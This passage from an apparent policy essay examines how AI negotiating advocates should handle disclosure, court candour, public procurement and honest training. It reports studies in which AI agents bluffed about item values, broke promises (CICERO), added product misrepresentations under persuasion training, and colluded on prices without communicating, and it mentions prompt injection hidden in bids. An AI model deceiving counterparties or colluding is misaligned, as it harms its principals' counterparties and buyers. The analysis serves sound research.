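Some parties with strong AIs will want to say so. A vendor's AI could write, "Our system gets a better price than nine in ten buyers expect. You'd save time by accepting 92." If this frightens the hospital into accepting, vendors with strong AIs will advertise them, and a vendor's silence will suggest that its AI is weak, which is the reverse of what the argument implies. Even if the claim is true, it is pressure, because it comes with a demand and gives the hospital no way to protect itself.

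For these reasons, a general duty for an advocate to disclose that it is the stronger AI would be hard to apply and open to abuse. The advocate should still never misstate its strength. If the vendor asks which model it is, the advocate can answer truthfully or follow a fixed policy of declining to say.

### Sharing what each side wants

The advocate could instead disclose facts about the deal, such as what the hospital values most. This can help the two sides find a better agreement, but it can also make them greedier. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten recent models in simulated markets and varied what each agent knew about the others.

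The experimenters never told an agent how strong its opponent was. They varied how much it knew about the other participants' values and costs, using three levels. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values and costs. At the middle level, it also got a rough indication of the others', such as the order in which they valued the goods. At the highest level, it got their exact figures. The experimenters put this information in the prompts, so the experiments also don't show what agents choose to reveal on their own.

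The largest losses came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, who each submitted one price without seeing the others'. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, until a buyer offered less than the seller asked. The table shows the gains from trade as a share of the maximum possible.

| Model | Order of values and costs known | Exact values and costs known |
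| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With exact figures, sellers on every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten offered prices further below what the goods were worth to them. As a result, many pairs that should have traded did not. Most tests used copies of one model, but Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with one another. All six combinations also did worse in the auction with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

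When one buyer and one seller bargained over a single good, exact figures sometimes led to more deals but split the surplus less evenly. In four-message negotiations, they raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but made its agreements much more lopsided. In six-message negotiations with exact figures, Grok 4.7's sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. On the hospital's contract, those shares would mean prices of about 99.5 and 67.

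Exact values were more useful when there were more kinds of goods to trade. With two kinds, moving from rankings to exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds, nine of the ten models achieved more with exact values, and the tenth hardly changed. In markets where agents dealing directly did better with rankings, a mediator that knew the exact values and aimed for the largest total gain came close to the best possible result.

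These markets were artificial and every value in them was known, so the percentages won't carry over to a software contract. But the results suggest that the hospital's advocate could sensibly start by saying that data export matters more to the hospital than the contract's length, without saying what either is worth. If the contract has many linked terms, the hospital could give exact values to a mediator that both sides trust.

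### Remedies that do more than a notice

If the advocate tells the vendor that it is probably stronger than the vendor's AI, the vendor still has to act on that information and may not have the time or staff to do so. Offering a remedy directly is often more useful than describing the problem.

Extra time is the easiest help to give. The hospital can keep its offer open for a week with little harm to itself, unless its old system is failing. The extra time helps only if someone at the vendor uses it, so the advocate should suggest what to check.

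A human reviewer at the vendor can catch a missing fee or a clause that the vendor's AI misread. California's new law takes this approach for consumers by combining notice about a chatbot with a route to a person. As with the hospital's own approvals, a reviewer is less likely to spot a poor price than such errors.

Giving the other side an equal model addresses the gap in strength directly. If the hospital's stronger AI would get a price of 70 and two equal AIs would settle at 80, paying for the vendor to use the same model would raise the hospital's purchase price by 10, which is far more than the model's fees. The vendor would also be right to distrust an AI that the hospital had set up, so it should choose and run the model itself, with the hospital at most paying for it. A purchasing platform that supplied the same model to both sides would be more practical than relying on one buyer's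 generosity.

For an ordinary contract, the advocate could close with a message like this:

> I am an AI system acting for the hospital. Before you accept, please have a person check the total price, the support fee and the exit clause. Our offer stays open until Friday, and we won't treat a correction as a refusal.

This makes no claim about which AI is stronger, so it can't be wrong about that or frighten anyone. It would be just as useful if the vendor's AI were the stronger one. If the vendor's AI contradicts itself or seems to be malfunctioning, the advocate should also ask for a person before continuing.

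### Whether the principal must agree

The hospital shouldn't be able to make its advocate pose as a human. Where Article 50 applies, the provider has to build the disclosure into the system, and elsewhere the ban on active deception forbids the pretense. The advocate also shouldn't need the hospital's permission to correct a known mistake, because the hospital has no right to the money.

The other disclosures do need the hospital's consent. The model's name is the hospital's business information, and the hospital paid for its market research. Giving the other side extra time or paying for a model for them may also cost the hospital money. The hospital can consent to most of this in advance in a signed mandate, for instance by letting the advocate hold any offer open for up to five working days and name the model if asked.

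A danger to someone's life is the difficult exception. Rule 1.6(b)(1) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules now permits, but doesn't require, lawyers to reveal a client's confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. An AI that found an aneurysm in the other side's X-rays should tell its principal and the principal's lawyer at once, urge them to disclose it, and refuse to complete the settlement while they conceal it. It is harder to justify the AI contacting the injured person directly, because it may have misread the image and a lawyer can have the image checked within hours.

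An AI advocate also needs its principal's consent to stay silent. The opinion in Spaulding's case doesn't record whether the defence lawyers asked their clients what to do. One of those clients, Zimmerman, had been driving the car in which Spaulding was hurt, and he might well have wanted his passenger to know.

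## Rules of court and of public procurement

Litigation and public procurement each change some of the answers that hold in private bargaining. In litigation, both sides owe the judge more candour than they owe each other. David Spaulding could reopen his settlement because the defence had kept silent towards the judge, not because it had kept silent towards him. In public procurement, the buyer has duties that a private hospital doesn't have.

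### What lawyers owe the judge

Bradford Tax Institute's *Rule 3.3* reproduces the American Bar Association's (ABA's) model rule on candour to courts:

- A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct an earlier one that was material.
- A lawyer who knows of legal authority in the controlling jurisdiction that directly harms the client's position must disclose it if opposing counsel hasn't.
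- A lawyer may not offer evidence known to be false. On learning that evidence already offered was false, the lawyer must put this right, if necessary by telling the court.
- In a hearing without the other side, a lawyer must tell the judge all the material facts, including the harmful ones.

The first three duties apply even when they require the lawyer to reveal a client's confidential information. None of them has an exception for bluffing like the one Rule 4.1 gives lawyers in negotiations. If a judge trying to settle the case asks whether the hospital would pay more than 85, its lawyer may decline to answer but may not falsely say no.

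Rule 3.3 requires more candour in one-sided hearings, because nobody is there to present the other side's case. An opponent whose AI misses most of the good points is somewhere between an absent opponent and an equal one. But the rule has no intermediate duty for such cases, so a stronger AI owes the judge the same candour however weak the opposing AI is.

Rule 3.4 directly protects the opponent. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.4 Fairness to Opposing Party and Counsel* bars a lawyer from unlawfully hiding or destroying evidence, helping a witness testify falsely, or making frivolous demands for documents. It also requires a reasonable effort to meet proper demands. The official comment, quoted in the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.4 Fairness to Opposing Party and Counsel*, describes the aim as "fair competition in the adversarial system".

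This rule matters more as AIs take over the exchange of documents before trial. *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy* (Murray, 2026) gives the example of a poorly supervised AI that systematically hides documents the other side is entitled to see. Murray counts this as a problem under Rule 3.4 and the rules on supervision, even though nobody at the firm intended it. A weaker opponent is less likely to notice the missing documents, so the side with the stronger AI should check a sample of the documents its AI held back.

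These rules bind lawyers, not AIs, and a lawyer who uses an AI remains responsible for following them. Professional bodies have begun to explain how. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on candour to courts and on AI systems authorised to act.

### The opponent cites a case that doesn't exist

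Suppose the hospital sues the vendor over a failed installation. The hospital's stronger AI checks the vendor's brief and finds that the brief cites a decision that doesn't exist.

The hospital's lawyer can list the false citations in the next filing or first ask the vendor's lawyer to correct them. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, accepts either, but says the court must be told if the other lawyer does nothing. Asking first is better when there is time, because it lets the weaker side correct its own mistake. This worked in April 2026, when the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told Sullivan & Cromwell about errors in an emergency motion, and Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its filings and wrote to the bankruptcy court. Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the best-known firms in the United States, so fabricated citations aren't only a problem for people with cheap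 tools.

Lawyers have no general duty to investigate everything an opponent files, as UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* points out. But judges increasingly expect them to check an opponent's citations. In the Minnesota case *Nuvola v. Wright*, the judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't looked up his opponent's cases. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), a federal appeals court said that opposing counsel's failure to catch two invented cases "gives us pause". *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (Hoffee and Berman, 2026) concludes that such rulings do not impose a formal duty.

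A party that misses the other side's false citations can lose the chance to recover legal fees. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The California court fined the lawyer $10,000 but awarded the other side no legal fees, because that side hadn't reported the fabrications. An Oregon court, by contrast, awarded just over $8,000 to a party that had reported fabrications. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a much larger award in New York to lawyers who uncovered false citations.

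ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog, in which Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, didn't notice, and later copied the cases into a draft order that the judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

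The main objection is cost. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) notes that many citations support uncontroversial points, and that the client must pay for someone to separate fabrications from typing errors. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Both points are good reasons not to fine people for missing an error, but they are weak excuses for not checking when a side has a strong AI that can check every citation in minutes and leave only the suspicious ones for a lawyer.

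The hospital usually wants to expose a fake case because the case hurts it. Its advocate faces a harder choice when the fake case helps the hospital, for instance by overstating what software vendors owe their customers. The hospital's lawyer can't rely on the case without making a false statement of law to the judge, and keeping quiet while the judge relies on it would leave the hospital with a judgment that might not survive an appeal. The advocate should report the fabrication whichever side it favours.

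The hospital may ask for its fees, but it should describe the error fairly. Courts can react strongly to such errors. In a California federal case that Barago describes, the judge let a party refile its motion without the hallucinated citations but forbade it to replace them with real ones. A party with a sound argument and a bad AI could lose the argument that way.

### The opponent misses a winning defence

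Now suppose the hospital sued two months after the end of the limitation period, the time the law allows for bringing a claim. The hospital's AI knows this, but the vendor's AI hasn't noticed.

The ABA's ethics committee considered this situation in Formal Opinion 94-387 (1994). *Report of the Committee on Ethics* (Ulrich, Elrod and colleagues, 1996) summarises its conclusions. A lawyer may negotiate over an expired claim without mentioning the deadline, and may not refuse to negotiate merely because the deadline has passed. The lawyer may also file the claim in court, unless local law forbids it, but may not say anything false about the limitation period or the facts that determine it. Moving the date of the failed installation by three months would therefore be a lie rather than a bluff.

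The committee reasoned that a claim remains valid after its deadline expires, but the defendant gains a defence, which it may use or ignore. The North Carolina State Bar's *2003 Formal Ethics Opinion 13* (2003) follows this reasoning and adds that a defendant who leaves the defence out of its answer loses it.

The lawyer must tell the client, however. Suppose the hospital claims 100 and has a 75% chance of winning if the vendor never notices the deadline. If the vendor notices with probability *r*, and the hospital then gets nothing, the claim is worth

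75(1 − *r*)

before legal costs. At *r* = 40%, that is 45. A hospital that doesn't know about the deadline might turn down 60 in the hope of something nearer 75.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the rule that the hospital must point out the missing support fee. The best justification for the difference is that the vendor misunderstood its own quote, whereas each side in a lawsuit is responsible for choosing its own legal arguments. A vendor might also choose not to rely on a deadline, for example to keep a customer, but it hasn't made that choice if its AI never mentioned the deadline. One member of the ABA committee dissented strongly, arguing that the opinion encouraged sharp practice and conflicted with the rule against dishonesty.

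According to the State Bar of Arizona, the committee held in another, stricter opinion, 95-397, that a lawyer must tell the court and the other side if the client has died, because silence would amount to a false statement. Everyone in a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiff is alive, but not that the plaintiff has checked the defendant's defences.

An AI advocate for a business can reasonably follow Opinion 94-387 when the other side is a business with a lawyer. It should tell its principal about the deadline, say nothing false, and leave the defence to the vendor. The case for silence is much weaker when the other side is an individual. In *Kimber v. Federal Financial Corp.* (1987), a federal court in Alabama held that a debt collector who knowingly sued a consumer on an expired debt had acted unfairly under federal law, since few consumers would know they had a defence. Without that rule,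 a collector with thousands of claims and a strong AI could profit from the people least able to notice that their debts had expired.

### The opponent overlooks a binding precedent

In the third case, the hospital's AI finds a decision by the state's highest court that limits what a buyer can recover for failed software. That ruling binds the trial judge and badly damages the hospital's claim. The vendor's AI has missed the decision.

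In court, the hospital's lawyer must disclose the adverse decision. This is the clearest departure from private bargaining, where the hospital could keep its legal research to itself. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* traces the duty to the ABA's canons of 1908. A 1935 ethics opinion applied the canons to overlooked decisions, but let the lawyer go on to argue that such a decision was wrong or didn't fit the case.

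The hospital must volunteer the harmful precedent because a judge who misses a binding decision may mislead later courts as well as reach the wrong result for the two parties. Overlooked evidence may also lead to the wrong result, but only for those parties, so the hospital can usually wait for the vendor to ask for harmful documents. It must hand them over if the vendor asks properly.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty reaches. The North Carolina State Bar's *2018 Formal Ethics Opinion 2* (2018) limits it to authority that binds the particular court, while the Federal Bar Association's *The FBA Ethics Minute* says that most states' rules go further. Lawyers take a risk when they leave out a decision because they could argue that it doesn't apply. The Federal Bar Association describes lawyers who did this and escaped further sanctions only because the judge thought their embarrassment,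 an apology and a payment by their firm were enough. When in doubt, the hospital's AI should include the decision and explain why it doesn't apply.

The rule covers only authority the lawyer knows about, which makes it hard to enforce. Some published cases involve lawyers who could hardly deny knowing. In *State v. Tyler* (2001), an Alaskan defence lawyer failed to mention a leading decision from a case he had handled. An AI's search log may show that it found the precedent, which makes knowledge easier to prove. But a lawyer could instruct the AI to report only helpful cases, and then truthfully claim ignorance. An AI advocate should refuse that instruction and show its lawyer every binding decision it finds, with the harmful ones first.

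A missed defence and an overlooked precedent can be hard to tell apart, since a limitation period is also a matter of law. In the State Bar of New Mexico's *Advisory Opinion 1987-2* (1987), the committee unanimously found no duty to tell the court about a limitation period that the opponent had overlooked, though its members gave three different reasons. The most useful reason is that the lawyer wasn't presenting that issue to the court. If the vendor never mentions a deadline, the hospital can stay silent, but if the vendor argues that a three-year limit applies and the hospital knows that the correct limit is two years, the hospital must say so.

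Rule 3.3 covers only what lawyers present to a court. If the hospital and the vendor settle by letter before anyone files a claim, the hospital may keep the precedent to itself, as long as it doesn't misstate the law. A weaker side is therefore safer once a judge is involved, at least on questions of law.

### People without a lawyer

Many people have no lawyer to check what a cheap model tells them. *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) repeats a figure from Anthropic that about 80% of civil litigants appear without a lawyer. It also describes large firms such as Freshfields and Quinn Emanuel using Claude on live cases, connected to legal databases so that it can read real decisions instead of recalling them. A tenant with a free chatbot may have a fairly good model and still lose to the landlord because only the landlord's AI can look things up.

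Some of this difference is cheap to remove. Anthropic has said that Claude users will get connections to the Free Law Project and other legal aid organisations at no extra cost. That would help the tenant avoid fake cases, but it wouldn't show them which facts matter or how to question a witness.

In European human rights law, the underlying principle is called equality of arms. Each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. In *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005), two campaigners with little money had defended themselves against a libel claim by McDonald's in a 313-day trial. The European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had treated them unfairly by denying them legal aid. The court didn't require complete equality, and it ruled against the state, not McDonald's.

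Equality of arms therefore doesn't oblige a hospital's AI to argue a former patient's case. It supports giving people without lawyers a tested AI with access to real case law, and it may also justify limits on how the stronger side uses its own AI. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that a judge caught a lawyer using a chatbot to answer questions at a hearing and banned the practice in her court. Whatever her reasons, such a ban also prevents a lawyer from gaining an advantage by using a better AI during the hearing.

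Helping only one side can create a new imbalance. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a father faced jail for unpaid child support, and the US Supreme Court worried that giving him a lawyer could make the case less fair to the mother, who had none. A court that lends an AI to one parent should offer one to the other parent too.

The stronger side's advocate should also change how it deals with such a person. Under Model Rule 4.3, lawyers may not imply to a person without a lawyer that they are neutral. If that person's interests conflict with their client's, the only legal advice they may give is to get a lawyer. An AI that chats warmly with a former patient about an unpaid bill could easily break both rules. It should say whom it acts for and suggest where to find free legal help. If the patient files a brief with invented cases, the AI should explain the problem in plain language and allow time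 for a correction before anyone asks for sanctions.

### AI and settlement talks

Lawyers in Law360's report already say that their clients' use of chatbots makes cases harder to settle, because it raises clients' hopes and brings inaccurate or irrelevant case law into the talks. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, adds that more people now consult AI before they hire a lawyer. These are lawyers' impressions rather than measurements, and lawyers have an interest in clients who don't second-guess them. Some clients may be right to question their lawyers' advice.

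The complaint is plausible all the same, as a standard model of settlement shows. Suppose the hospital sues for 100 and each side would spend 15 on a trial. Let *h* be the hospital's estimate of its chance of winning and *v* the vendor's estimate of the same chance. The hospital will accept anything above 100*h* − 15, and the vendor will pay up to 100*v* + 15. They can settle if

100*h* − 15 ≤ 100*v* + 15, or *h* − *v* ≤ 0.3.

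Before the AI debates run by Prasad and Nguyen, each side put its own chance of winning at about 73% on average. If both parties' AIs are that confident, *h* is 0.73 and *v* is 0.27.

| What the two AIs believe | Least the hospital accepts | Most the vendor pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side has a 50% chance | 35 | 65 |
| Only the hospital's AI is overconfident | 58 | 65 |
| Both AIs are overconfident | 58 | 42 |

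If one side's AI is overconfident, the range of settlements both sides would accept narrows, and if both AIs are, it can disappear. An AI advocate therefore serves its own principal by giving it the same estimate of the odds that it would give the other side. The side with the stronger AI can help by sending its best precedents early, with copies of the decisions, so that the other side's lawyer can check them. It loses little by doing this, since those precedents would come out at trial anyway.

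Clients should also know when an AI is negotiating for them. Murray gives the example of a lawyer who lets an AI negotiate a settlement without telling the client or getting consent, which raises problems under the rules on the client's authority and on communication. Kim warns in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* that people can expose what they tell a mediator in private by putting it into an unvetted AI tool. For example, a plaintiff who asks a chatbot whether to accept 50 reveals to anyone who can read the chat that they might settle for that amount.

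### When the buyer is a public body

In Opinion 94-387, the ABA committee refused to hold government lawyers to a higher standard, with one member dissenting. Ulrich and colleagues recount that Abner Mikva, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, had also favored a higher standard and thought government lawyers should drop obviously pointless litigation. Procurement law is clearer because it puts duties directly on public buyers.

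Article 18 of the European Union's Directive 2014/24 requires public bodies to treat bidders equally and without discrimination, and to act transparently and proportionately. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has long required contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, to treat contractors impartially and fairly. It also requires them to buy at "fair and reasonable prices", a different standard from the lowest price a weak opponent will accept.

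In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to cut the FAR back to provisions required by statute or necessary for sound procurement. Officials then issued shorter text part by part, and agencies adopted it through temporary deviations ahead of formal rulemaking. An AI trained on the old regulation may therefore cite section numbers that no longer match the current text, so government buyers should give it the version their agency applies.

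The hospital's contract is too small for the EU directive, which in 2026 applies to local bodies' purchases of goods and most services from 216,000 euros. Suppose instead that a public authority buys the same software for fifty hospitals. At 80,000 dollars each, the total is 4 million dollars. One bidder's weak AI leaves out the support fee of 8,000 dollars per hospital and bids 3.6 million.

Under section 14.407 of the long-standing FAR text, which covers sealed bids, the contracting officer must examine every bid for mistakes. An officer who suspects a mistake must point it out and ask the bidder to verify the bid. Just asking the bidder to confirm the price isn't enough, because a careless bidder would confirm it without checking. The next step depends on the evidence and the other bids. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

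| Bid | Intended bid | Best rival bid | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | The bidder can correct the price to 4.0 if its worksheets clearly prove both the mistake and the intended price |
| 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 | The bidder can withdraw if it proves the mistake, and the rival wins |
| 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | The bidder can correct the price to 3.8 only if the tender documents and the bid itself show that figure |

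The third case is the strictest because it takes the contract away from a rival. Officials traditionally open sealed bids in public, so a bidder could see that it had narrowly lost and then invent a mistake. AI-written worksheets would be weak protection against this, since an AI can produce convincing ones in seconds. Bidders should keep dated records from before the opening.

European law leads to a different result in the first case. Article 69 of the directive requires the buyer to ask for an explanation when a bid looks abnormally low, and to consider the answer before rejecting the bid. Article 56 lets the buyer ask bidders to clarify or complete documents, provided it treats them equally. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *SAG ELV Slovensko* (2012) that a clarification may correct obvious errors but may not become a new offer. A bidder therefore stays in the competition if it explains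 how it can provide support for 3.6 million, but will usually be excluded if it asks for another 0.4 million.

### How a buyer's AI should treat a spoiled bid

A private hospital with a stronger AI should correct a known mistake before it accepts a quote. A public buyer has to go further and look for mistakes, and has to look equally hard at every bid. If its AI recalculates the totals in one bid, it should recalculate them all, including those from bidders that officials would rather not hire. The message to the bidder might read:

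> Your price of 3.6 million doesn't appear to include yearly support, which the tender requires for all fifty hospitals. Please tell us by Thursday whether it does, and show where.

This message tells the bidder what to check without suggesting a new price or revealing other bidders' prices. An official should approve it and decide what to do with the answer, because losing bidders may challenge both the message and the decision.

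The AI must be less helpful when a bid is weak but not mistaken. Suppose a bidder's software exports data very well, but its AI described this feature in one vague sentence. A private buyer could call and ask about it, but a public buyer generally has to score the sentence as written, since inviting one bidder to improve its answer would be unfair to the rest. In American negotiated procurements, the lawful way to help is to open discussions, in which the agency must tell every bidder still in the running about the significant weaknesses in its bid.

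If a bid contains hidden instructions to the buyer's AI, the AI should ignore them and send the passage to an official. The EU directive allows buyers to exclude a bidder that has tried to influence the decision improperly. The official should still ask how the text got there, because a small company may not know that its AI or an outside consultant put it in.

Government suppliers also have a duty of candour that sellers to private buyers lack. For negotiated contracts above a threshold in the millions of dollars, American law requires suppliers to hand over their cost or pricing data and certify that it is accurate, complete and current. If it isn't, the government can reduce the price afterwards. The duty covers facts, such as a subcontractor's quote, but not the supplier's judgment about what might happen. Because of the threshold, and exceptions for commercial products and for prices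 set by real competition, the duty would rarely cover ordinary scheduling software.

Where the duty does apply, a supplier's AI may not keep its costs private the way the vendor's AI keeps its limit of 60 private. The duty also creates a practical problem for a good AI that updates its cost estimates every hour. It may learn something relevant just before the parties agree on a price, and the supplier has to disclose the facts behind that update too.

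### Companies that negotiate with suppliers by AI

Private companies have more freedom, and some already let AI negotiate with suppliers on a large scale. Walmart, the best-known example, uses a chatbot from the negotiation software company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers too small to get much of a human buyer's time.

A 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, co-written by a Walmart executive, gives the company's own figures. In a Canadian trial with 89 suppliers, the chatbot reached agreement with 64%, against a target of 20%, and saved an average of 1.5%. Walmart also got longer payment terms. The company reported agreements with 68% of suppliers and average savings of 3% after it extended the system to other countries. Walmart later said that three in four suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person.

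These numbers measure Walmart's gains much better than its suppliers'. If a supplier borrows at 10% a year, waiting an extra 30 days for payment costs it about 0.8% of the invoice, which is over half the saving in the Canadian trial. Some suppliers may have received something they valued more in return, such as a longer contract. The suppliers' preference for the chatbot is also hard to interpret, because the alternative for many of them was probably no negotiation.

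Newer evidence is more about adoption than results. Pactum raised $54 million in June 2025, which suggests large buyers want its product. An independent comparison would have to record what suppliers gained and lost, and whether those with their own AI did better.

A public authority could not use Walmart's method unchanged. Walmart can offer one supplier better terms than another because the first was easier for its chatbot to persuade. A public buyer running a competition would have to justify that difference to every losing bidder.

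### When several bidders use the same model

Multiple bids protect a buyer only if the bidders compete with one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested this in a game where three to eight AI agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In theory, sellers of identical goods should undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

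When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Economic theory explains why repeated sales make this possible. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit of 1 in each round. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which the price falls to cost and nobody earns anything. If a seller values each round's profit at a fraction *d* of the previous round's, colluding pays when

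1 ÷ [*n*(1 − *d*)] ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With three sellers, *d* must be at least 0.67, and with eight, at least 0.875. Adding bidders should therefore make collusion harder. This protection may be weaker when the bidders are copies of one model, because copies tend to reason alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name.

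Similarity between agents can also break up collusion. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. The pricing experiment is closer to an online shop than to a sealed tender, where bidders can't see and match prices before they commit. The danger for a public buyer is greatest when the same few companies bid every year and the buyer publishes each winning price.

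American competition law forbids agreements to fix prices or rig bids, but it may not cover three vendors that each license the same AI and never communicate. Even if they all bid 95, they may not have agreed to anything. The law is clearer when a shared tool passes on rivals' secrets. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for allegedly letting landlords use one another's confidential data, and a settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict that use.

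Since a public buyer can't count on a court to undo such prices, it should watch for them. It can ask each bidder which AI system set its price, estimate a reasonable price before opening the bids, and refer a sudden run of identical bids to the competition authorities. A bidder's advocate should base its price on its own principal's costs and refuse any rival's offer to coordinate, even if coordination would earn more.

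A buyer that scores proposals with one AI model may favour bidders who used the same model to write theirs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models or people, and today's models may do the same with bids. The buyer can have a model from another developer score the same proposals and ask a person to review any large differences between the scores.

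### When both sides use the same model

Two copies of a model don't automatically share secrets. The hospital's limit of 100 is in its advocate's instructions, which the vendor's copy can't read. Leaks come from the systems and people around the model, such as a shared account, stored memories, or a consultant who advises both sides in one workspace. Murray describes a similar risk inside a single organisation, where an AI that searches internal files may show confidential material to the wrong employee.

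The vendor could also give the copy it controls the hospital's role and run it with limits of 90, 100 and 110, to see which limit produces the offers the hospital has actually made. If only the copy with a limit of 100 opens at 70 and then offers 84, 91 and 95, as the hospital did, the vendor has a good estimate of the hospital's limit without having seen anything confidential. The hospital's use of a common model makes this easier, as does telling the vendor which model it is. The imitation would be much less accurate if the hospital set its prices with a separate program that the vendor doesn't have.

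A platform that supplies AI to both sides should keep each side's instructions, memories and logs separate, and not use either side's data to train the other's advocate. It can test the separation by planting a distinctive false limit, such as 97.31, in one side's files and checking whether it influences the other side's offers.

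## Training an AI to follow these norms

A developer could fit the norms for an AI advocate on one page. The advocate should say nothing false or misleading about a checkable fact, correct the mistakes it notices, never tamper, and stay within its principal's limits. Training a model to follow these norms while it tries to win is harder, because the usual way to make a model good at negotiating is to reward it for good deals, which can also reward the lies that produce them.

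### Rewarding only the result

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, had two parties divide a few books, hats and balls. Each party had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the full set, and neither scored anything without a deal. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluently but compromised too easily, so they had a second copy practise against it and rewarded that copy for the points it scored.

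This kind of training gives credit to whole conversations. If the model usually scores 6 and gets 8 this time, every word it wrote becomes a little more likely, with more weight on the words near the end. The calculation doesn't show which sentence earned the extra 2 points, or whether it was true.

The agents learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the two hats first asked for everything except the ball. It then "gave up" the four books, kept both hats and scored 10 out of 10, while the person scored 6. The people in the original data had generally been honest, so Lewis and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to deceive just by pursuing their goal. Asking for unwanted books is a bluff rather than a lie, but the same training would have reinforced making false statements just as readily.

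Meta tried to make its AI CICERO (2022) honest. CICERO plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at once. One part of CICERO planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages to match the plan. CICERO scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games, and Meta described it as largely honest and helpful. Peter Park and colleagues later studied the game records and disagreed. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that the two of them could attack.

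An AI whose messages match its current plan can still break its promises when the plan changes. The hospital's advocate might truthfully tell the vendor on Monday that an offer will stay open until Friday, then withdraw it on Wednesday because a rival vendor has cut its price. To catch this, a grader has to compare what the advocate said with what it later did.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied sales pitches instead of conversations. Two small models, Llama and Qwen, each wrote pairs of pitches for real electronics products, and 20 simulated customers chose one pitch from each pair. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then compared pitches for new products with the product descriptions and flagged misrepresentations.

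| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one pitch, a trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. The models added such details even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Training also made the pitches more persuasive to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

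The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more. The study is good evidence that models can become less honest when training doesn't reward honesty, but weaker evidence that lying increases sales.

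Newer work on bargaining suggests the same. The small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit became less honest, although nobody rewarded deception. By contrast, the buyer trained in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* never went over its budget, probably because overspending lowers a buyer's score. Rewarding results can teach an AI to follow a norm if breaking it makes the results worse, but it can't be relied on to teach honesty, because a successful lie makes the results better.

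### A training design

A developer therefore has to make violations count in the score. One way to do this has four parts, and researchers have already tried some of them in negotiation.

The first step is to turn the norms into labels that a grader can apply to a single message or action. For example, a grader can check whether an advocate quoted a rival price that doesn't exist, but it can't reliably judge whether the advocate was "considerate". Developers' published honesty rules are a starting point, but they need to be made this specific.

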